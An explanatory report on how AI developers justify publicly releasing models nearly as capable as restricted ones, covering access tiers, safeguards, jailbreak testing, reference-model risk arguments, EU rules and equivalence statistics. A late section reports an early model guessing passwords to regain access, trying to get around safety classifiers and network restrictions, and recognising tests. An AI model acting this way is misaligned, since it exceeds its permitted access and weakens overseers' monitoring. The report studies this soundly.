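# Justifying the public release of AI models nearly as capable as restricted ones

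## How AI models came to be split into public and restricted versions

AI developers decide who may use each model they train and on what terms. Since April 2026, two large American developers, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), have limited some of their models to approved users, mainly because they worry that the models could help people break into computer systems. Anthropic also sells public models that are nearly as capable as the ones it restricts. Some of its public and restricted products are the same trained model with different safeguards.

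Publicly releasing a model nearly as capable as a restricted one needs a justification, because the developer has already told the public that a model of about this strength could do serious harm. The developer has to show that the public model lacks the dangerous ability, that the developer can stop customers from using that ability, or that customers could get the same help elsewhere. How much of this use a developer can stop depends first on how much access customers have to the model.

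### Levels of access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who has it.

At the narrowest level of access, only the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can log every exchange, and can retrain the model or switch it off without affecting customers. Staff use still carries some risk, because a model that works inside a company's systems can damage them. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic restricted in this way. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review of the model's behavior that Anthropic held before opening an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026. This was the company's first such review.

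At the next level, the developer gives access to vetted partners, which are outside organizations it has picked or checked. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so they don't receive the weights. The developer knows who each partner is and can write the permitted purpose into the terms. For example, Anthropic's partners may use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. The developer can also cut off one partner without affecting the others.

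General access means that any customer can use the model, through an app or a paid programming interface (an API). The developer still hosts the model and so keeps a good deal of control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, update safeguards, investigate abuse, revoke access and discontinue the model. But the developer gives up most of its knowledge of who is asking and why. Monitoring also depends on keeping records. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic told business customers that it would retain all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. It does not require this for general use of Claude Opus 5, a public model it considers less dangerous. Withdrawing access blocks future requests, but a user who has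 already obtained a working attack program keeps it.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model file itself and loses all the powers on Toh and Jain's list over every downloaded copy. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model unobserved and train away its safety behavior. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model are therefore a poor guide to what altered copies will do, and the developer cannot recall any of those copies.

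### Uplift, dual use, safeguards and system cards

Developers try to measure a model's harm as uplift, the help it gives someone beyond what they could get without it. Anthropic uses the word for information or advice that helps malicious actors cause serious harm and that they could not have found elsewhere, for instance with a search engine. Instructions that anyone can look up therefore give no uplift, and a model's uplift shrinks as other available tools catch up with it.

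Most of the abilities in question are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. Security engineers and attackers both look for weaknesses in software, for example. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, complained that commercial models refuse much legitimate security work "because analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one", according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). His company had needed to examine malicious code during an incident.

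Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse of a model. Developers check users' identities, monitor traffic and train models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering. Dual use makes these safeguards hard to tune, because a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders.

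Developers report their tests in a system card, usually on the day they announce the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, use inside the company, biological, chemical and cyber abilities, the model's ability to improve AI, and safeguards. Outside groups often contribute to the testing, but the system card is still a company's account of its own product. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to government organizations, among others, for testing.

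### From GPT-2 to structured access

As early as February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, which wrote plausible passages of text, because it worried that people would use the model to produce false news and spam in bulk. It published a small version at once, larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the delay a general precaution by a company that did not know what it had. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, though he considers the worry reasonable for its time. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI and others time to study it but gave OpenAI little lasting control, because it could not take back the weights it had published.

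Over the next few years, researchers described ways for developers to keep more control. In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which the developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface where it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. This control is why hosting matters so much to the 2026 releases. In 2023, Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights in between. According to Toh and Jain's summary of her argument, each step trades control for openness. A developer that decides against full release therefore still has several choices, and Anthropic took one of them in April 2026.

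### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

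One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this work without human guidance.

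A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, is more relevant to the decision. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all since repaired, but when Anthropic asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic reran the experiment. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had complete, working exploits by morning, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. This is probably the clearest sign of uplift in the announcement, because these engineers would have struggled to do the work themselves.

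Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The card rates catastrophic risk as low overall and concludes, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low under general release. The case for withholding the model therefore rested largely on cyberattacks and on the judgment of the company's leadership. Anthropic had set no threshold in advance for withholding it, so it also had none for deciding when a similar model would be safe to sell.

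Outsiders disagreed about the motive. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to get publicity, but thought the caution was warranted here. He looked up the OpenBSD repair in the public code history and found that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the data-transfer tool curl, who had seen AI-written security reports go from mostly worthless to mostly real within months, though they were talking about AI tools in general.

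InfoQ quotes skeptics who suspected marketing, recalled GPT-2, or guessed that the model was too expensive to offer widely. Cost is hard to rule out as a second motive. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and it charged $10 for the model of this class that it released to the public two months later. But the repaired flaws were real, and they would be no less dangerous if Anthropic also had a commercial motive.

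### Project Glasswing and the promise of a later release

Anthropic gave the restricted model to the members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before attackers have similar tools. Its launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Google joined even though it builds competing models. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

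The program depended on a head start of uncertain length. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the bottleneck had moved from finding them to checking, disclosing and repairing them. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

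From the first day, Anthropic had also said it wanted to offer "Mythos-class models at scale" eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these first on a less risky Opus model. In the June 2 post, it wrote that it had not yet developed robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards robust enough for general release. It credited several months of work but did not explain what had changed since June 2. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

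### Releases and restrictions since April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic has kept this pairing through two upgrades, the second announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cheaper Opus models, which are public and separate from this pairing, also approach the restricted models in capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes that model as close to Fable 5 in general ability but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, and *Claude Opus 5.5* describes its successor as matching Fable 5.1 on most work.

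OpenAI likewise gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity. Its broader restrictions have had different origins. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the Trump administration asked for the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came later than rumored. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* notes that OpenAI had paused some model work after an incident involving Hugging Face. Businesses received Astra first, and OpenAI said it was its first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cyber ability, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Astra's successor launched more widely, to individual subscribers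 as well as businesses, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted partners in Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| June 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more vetted organizations | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: general access; Mythos 5: vetted partners | Axios |
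| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after a US government directive | O'Brien |
| June 26 | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Anthropic began restoring access | O'Brien |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers approved by the US government | O'Brien |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | General access | Fortune |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1: general access; Mythos 5.1: vetted partners | Axios |
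| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Businesses first, in a phased release | Ruberry |
| By October 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | General access, with a less restricted version for vetted security teams | Anthropic |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: general access; Mythos 5.2: vetted organizations | Anthropic |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, and developers through the API | Rojas |

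## The arguments for releasing a model close to a restricted one

Developers can give five reasons for selling a model that comes close to one they restrict:

- Safeguards block the dangerous uses.
- The public model is weaker at the dangerous task.
- Other companies already offer the same ability.
- Wide access does more good than harm.
- The new model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed.

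A single announcement often combines several of these arguments, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would prove the developer wrong. There is also no agreed standard of proof. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices often depart from established risk management.

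### Safeguards block the dangerous uses

Anthropic relied mainly on this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management there, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model could help users do serious harm in certain areas, such as cyberattacks.
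2. The safeguards cover all of those areas.
3. The safeguards stop users from getting harmful help, even users who try to get around them.
4. Therefore the model is safe enough for general access with its safeguards on.

People who make this argument concede that the underlying model is dangerous, so their case depends on the safeguards. The best support is a record of skilled attackers failing to break them. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

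Anthropic does not expect to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but it aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can catch attackers before they operate at scale. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the company's monitoring is fast enough. It would fail if attackers could share an easy jailbreak, if the safeguards didn't cover a harmful use, or if someone stole the weights, since the thief could run the model without the safeguards.

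### The public model is weaker at the dangerous task

A developer can instead argue that the public model lacks the ability that made the other one too dangerous to sell. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting software flaws, though nearly as good at finding them. The argument is:

1. The developer restricted the stronger model because of a particular ability.
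2. The new model is much worse at it.
3. What the new model can still do is too little to cause severe harm.
4. Therefore the developer can offer the new model to everyone.

Side-by-side tests of the dangerous task, with safeguards off, can show that one model is much worse at it than another, but the weaker model may still be capable enough to be dangerous.

A model that is weaker than a restricted one at one hacking skill may not be weaker at others. The UK institute tested early versions of Opus 5 and judged that, once it had a way in, the model could attack small company networks with weak security about as well as Mythos 5 could. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because the institute built its practice networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, while Anthropic's tests mostly required new exploits against particular programs. Anthropic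 also put safeguards much like Fable 5's on Opus 5, so it did not rely only on the model being less capable.

### Other companies already offer the same ability

When the US government's directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in mid-June, Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company replied that the ability on display was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)". The general argument is:

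1. People who want to misuse the model can get equally good help elsewhere, just as cheaply and easily.
2. Withholding the model would therefore not stop them.
3. Therefore releasing it adds little risk.

A developer can support the claim that rivals already offer the same abilities by running the same tasks on their models. Anthropic found that the Fable 5 jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is good evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but it doesn't justify releasing Fable 5 as a whole. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, so rivals could not already have been supplying those abilities.

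The argument also fails if the rival model blocks the same requests, costs much more or takes more skill to use. And because every developer can point to the others, the total risk can grow while each release seems to add little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk assessment if such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

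The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument for one purpose, which is deciding which models' weights must be protected from theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

### Wide access does more good than harm

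When it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the capabilities of such models "have the potential to do profound good for the world". As a case for general access, this becomes:

1. General access brings large benefits.
2. The developer could not get most of those benefits by giving access only to vetted users.
3. The benefits outweigh the risk that remains after safeguards.
4. Therefore the developer should release the model.

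Some of Anthropic's examples support public release better than others. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 updated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Ordinary businesses can get that kind of benefit only if they have access to the model. Anthropic also cited drug design work that its own experts sped up about tenfold with Mythos 5. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the public could not use Fable 5 in the same way. The drug design example is therefore a better argument for giving vetted biologists access than for public release.

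Anthropic makes a more specific argument about defenders. It lets all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws because finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers who lack the source code have to search those instead. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't stop attackers from searching open-source software. Anyone can read the source code of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, whose flaws Anthropic cited when it restricted Mythos Preview.

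The best support for the defender argument would be evidence that wide access leads people to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Project Glasswing is a warning, because its partners were soon finding flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them.

Comparing the benefits with the risk is even harder. Anthropic promises to explain in its periodic risk assessments whether the benefits justify the risks, but its policy gives no method for weighing a business's savings against a small chance of disaster. The company also has a financial interest in the answer. Nolan noted that it released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing.

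### The new model is no riskier than one already assessed

A full assessment of catastrophic risk takes time and specialists. In an uplift trial, for example, people attempt a task with and without the model's help. A developer that releases a new model every month or two cannot easily repeat all of this, so it compares the new model with an earlier one, called the reference model. The argument is:

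1. A full assessment found that the reference model's risk was acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable in any way that affects the risk.
3. The new model behaves no worse, and its safeguards, tools and users make it no more dangerous.
4. Nothing else has happened to make the earlier assessment out of date.
5. Therefore the new model's risk is acceptable too.

Side-by-side tests and a full list of what has changed would support an argument that relies on an earlier model's assessment. One important difference that nobody tested would defeat it. A mistake in the original assessment also carries over to every later model that relies on that assessment.

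### How the Opus 5 system card carries over earlier findings

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 makes this kind of argument about biological weapons, the automation of AI research and misbehavior by the model itself.

Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Opus 5's biological weapons risk. It skipped uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. But the skipped tests are among those most likely to show whether that judgment was correct. The automated tests did not settle the question, since Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and slightly better on some.

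Anthropic also drew evidence from a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in its first run, after giving up on the requirement to avoid the similar protein, and none in its second. In both runs it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, and better instructions or later training might fix that problem.

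The choice of reference model is also a problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked most biology requests because it was no longer sure that its older, narrower blocks were enough. Yet it gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, the older model that answered requests redirected from Fable 5. Showing that Opus 5 is no riskier than Mythos 5 cannot justify this, because Anthropic did not offer the public Mythos 5's biology abilities under such light protection, so it needed to show that Opus 5 was clearly weaker in biology. Its evidence was the protein experiment and a test in which Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures when both could study earlier attempts.

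Anthropic had more new evidence on AI research, because its staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their own work before release. It concluded that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold, for the same two reasons it had given for Mythos 5: AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no more worrying tendencies, so it kept its rating of the risk from misbehavior at "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". That rating comes from a separate report on Mythos Preview, which the Fable 5 system card had updated, and the full reasoning is spread across both documents.

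### Risk reports and system cards

Anthropic can keep its system cards short on some risks because it also publishes longer documents called Risk Reports. Under the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk from misbehavior or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It describes how each kind of catastrophe might happen, how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. A system card explains how one new model changes the latest overall assessment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the two documents overlap but Risk Reports go further in assessing overall risk.

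This is a reasonable division of work if the last Risk Report is sound and recent. Between reports, the policy requires a separate risk analysis of a new public model only if the company determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analyzed publicly. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly". It also counts a system card as a public analysis, so each release can raise the level of capability that would require a new analysis, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger the requirement.

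The next Risk Report should reveal such a series, because it has to cover every public model. But two Risk Reports can be six months apart, and Anthropic put at least five models on general sale in the five months between June 9 and November 9, 2026. This leaves the company a lot of flexibility, which the blogger Zvi calls the policy's fundamental design principle in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

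The original assessments also involve judgment. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the case for releasing a later model relies on such an assessment, it is subject to the same uncertainty.

### The EU rule on similarly safe models

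The EU's Code of Practice sets formal conditions for this kind of argument. AI companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gave the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its larger and smaller models) at the same time. The speaker said that if the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the others, it should not have to start again for each one.

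Samwald and colleagues apply the rule to one type of risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- The model went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
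- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- After looking for risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
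- The company knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

These conditions would make some comparisons with Opus 5 awkward. Under the rule, a "model" is a single version with its own safeguards. If Anthropic chose Fable 5 as the reference for cyberattacks, it would have to explain why letting all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws does not materially raise the risk. If it chose Mythos 5 as the reference for biological weapons, it would have to rely on the allowance for minor increases, because Opus 5 scored slightly higher on a virology test.

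A company whose model qualifies for a given risk does less work and faces less scrutiny. It does not have to give independent evaluators free access to monitor that risk after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip updating that report every six months. However, outsiders are then less likely to notice if the comparison was wrong. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

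### How small increases add up

Comparing each model only with the one before it can allow a large increase in risk. Suppose the fully assessed model scored 70 on a test of a dangerous ability, and the developer treats a new model as equivalent if it scores no more than 3 points above the model it is compared with.

| Release | Highest score allowed, compared with the previous release | Highest score allowed, compared with the fully assessed model |
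|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 |
| 2 | 76 | 73 |
| 3 | 79 | 73 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 |
| 5 | 85 | 73 |

If the developer compares each model only with the previous release, a margin of *m* points allows an increase of *n* × *m* points after *n* releases. With a margin of 3 points, the fifth release after the only fully assessed model can score 15 points more than that model, although every step was within the limit.

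Measurement error makes this harder to notice. On Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest the company had measured, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic called the scores statistically indistinguishable, which is fair for one comparison because the uncertainty range for Opus 5 was 158.0 to 167.3. But with a range that wide, several small, real increases in a row could each look like no change.

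The remedy is to keep the reference model fixed. The developer compares every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, and does another full assessment when a model exceeds the margin. If that model passes, it can become the new reference. The EU conditions seem to require this, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment should not qualify as a reference.

Developers also need to repeat the full assessment periodically, even if scores stay within the margin. When models score at or near the maximum on a test, a more dangerous model would look equal to a less dangerous one. Anthropic dropped one cybersecurity benchmark from the Opus 5 system card because the best models had already reached that level. Attackers can also find better tools and methods while the model stays the same.

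Anthropic's Risk Reports could serve as these periodic assessments if they include the expensive tests that system cards leave out. Anthropic's policy calls for evaluations of every model a report covers, but it does not specify uplift trials or expert red-teaming. It also allows the company to analyze similar models together if the company justifies the grouping.

### Why arguments about misuse don't cover a model that misbehaves

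Most of these arguments assume a person who wants to do harm and needs the model's help, but a misaligned model, one that acts in ways its developer did not intend, can do harm on its own. While Anthropic's staff were trying out an early version of Opus 5, the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic's monitoring also found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic did not consider them a significant risk.

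Blocking harmful requests does little to prevent a model's own misbehavior, because the request that leads to it may be innocent. Vetting users doesn't prevent it either, since that request can come from a trusted engineer. If rivals already sell similar models, a new one may give attackers little they don't have, but its misbehavior would still add to any damage the others do.

Anthropic's policy therefore treats misaligned models as a separate threat that calls for different evidence. That evidence includes limits on what a model can access inside the company, monitoring of its behavior, and tests of whether it could carry out sabotage unnoticed and whether it tends to deceive people.

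Equally capable models can behave differently, so a developer cannot infer good behavior from equal capability. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's measures of alignment, but a later model could do worse. Good test results are not conclusive, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic found elevated signs that Opus 5 recognized tests, though fewer than in some other recent models. It used real company code in its tests to make them harder to recognize, and thought that test recognition was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

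## Testing whether two models are equally capable

Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 on useful work but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so both claims compare Opus 5 with that model. They can both be true because they concern different tasks, but they need different evidence.

### Near-equality and upper limits

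To show that two models are nearly equal at useful work, a developer has to show that any difference between them is small, whichever model is ahead. If the developer is wrong, some customers get a slightly worse product than they expected.

To claim that a new model is safe, its developer needs to set an upper limit on what it can do, for example by showing that it can write a working exploit for fewer than 1% of the flaws in a certain kind of software. The developer should demand more confidence in this claim because a mistake could lead to serious harm. Showing that the new model nearly equals a restricted one does not support a safety claim, because a model that equals a restricted one at a dangerous task should also be held back. An average over many tasks is weak evidence too, since two models can have the same average while one is far better at the dangerous task.

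Setting an upper limit on a model's success rate takes a lot of testing, even if the model fails every time. If it fails all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of 14%, and bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures. Even 1% may be too high if attackers can retry many times, since someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate will probably succeed at least once.

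### Planning the comparison

A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Name the tasks, and define success on each one, before testing.
2. Fix the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will still count as "about equal".
3. Give both models an equally good chance to show what they can do.
4. Run enough separate tasks to detect a difference as large as the margin.
5. Report the difference between the scores with an interval showing how uncertain it is.

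The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference between the models. For useful work, it could be the smallest gap that customers would notice. For a dangerous task, it could be the smallest increase in capability that would make the developer choose stronger safeguards. A developer that picks the margin after seeing the results can always choose one that its model meets.

Testing a model on more tasks is more informative than repeating the same tasks. If a tester runs 50 tasks five times each, the 250 results show how consistent the model is on those 50 tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how it performs on other tasks than results from 250 different tasks would be.

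### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two models are equal and rejects that assumption only if the results would be surprising under it. A small number of results is rarely surprising enough. If one model solves 16 of 20 tasks and another solves 12, for example, the difference of 20 percentage points isn't statistically significant. A developer that wanted to report "no significant difference" could therefore just run a small test.

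Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The tester assumes that the models differ by at least the margin, and has to collect enough evidence to reject that. The standard method is called two one-sided tests. Let *d* be the new model's score minus the reference model's score, and let *m* be the margin. The tester must reject both of these possibilities:

- The new model is worse by *m* or more (*d* ≤ −*m*).
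- The new model is better by *m* or more (*d* ≥ *m*).

If the tester uses the usual 5% error rate for each test, passing both is the same as finding that the whole 90% interval for *d* lies between −*m* and *m*. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* independent tasks, the interval is approximately:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.645 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

As an illustration, suppose that a new model scores 79.4%, the reference model scores 80%, and the margin is 5 points.

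| Independent tasks per model | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Within the 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.2 to +6.0 | No |
| 2,000 | −2.7 to +1.5 | Yes |

The scores are the same in both rows, but only the larger test shows that the models are about equal. With 200 tasks, even two identical scores of 80% would not show this, because the interval would extend 6.6 points each way. If the models really were equal at 80%, the tester would need to run each one on about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that they are about equal.

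Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results on each one can reduce that number. If the two models in the illustration got different results on only 10% of the same 200 tasks, the interval would shrink to between −4.3 and +3.1, which is within the margin. Developers usually run the same tasks on both models, so outsiders could do this calculation if developers published the results for each task.

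For a dangerous ability such as hacking, only the second test matters, because a model that is much worse than expected is not a safety concern. The developer just has to show that the top of the interval is below the limit.

### Drawing out each model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Small changes in elicitation can affect a model's score. In ExploitBench, a test by outside researchers, models try to write exploits for 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They earn up to 16 points for steps towards full control. Anthropic found that Opus 5 averaged 9.62 points without intervention and 10.14 when the test software prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early.

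Testers also have to choose the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. ExploitBench puts every model in an identical harness, while a larger test called ExploitGym runs each model in the harness its developer recommends. Results from an identical harness are simpler to interpret, but that harness may suit one model better than another. To find the upper limit of a model's capability, testers should use the best harness they can find, because attackers will do the same. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, Mythos Preview was the only model that had gained full control in the standard ExploitBench harness. One other model had done it on two of the 41 flaws, using proprietary software.

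Testers should use the version of the model that people will get. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes a dispute about Mythos Preview partly to differences between versions. Some skeptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this was true of an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

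Scores from different publications may not be comparable, even if the test has the same name. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. Epoch AI lists a score of 36.7% for Mythos 5, taken from that model's launch. In the Opus 5 system card, which uses nine of the test's challenges, Mythos 5 scored 47.0% and Opus 5 scored 33.7%. Comparing Opus 5's score with the older figure would give a gap of 3 points, but the gap on the same nine challenges was 13 points.

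For its biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots of Opus 5 from different points in training and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate an upper limit on the model's capability, because it is likely to err on the high side. But if it were used to test whether two models are equally capable, it would favor whichever model had more snapshots.

### Opus 5 and Fable 5 on useful work

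Anthropic's general tests support its claim about useful work. These are percentages from the system card:

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 79.2 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 68.8 | 69.7 | 59.0 |
| FrontierCode (changes to open-source projects) | 53.4 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.8 |
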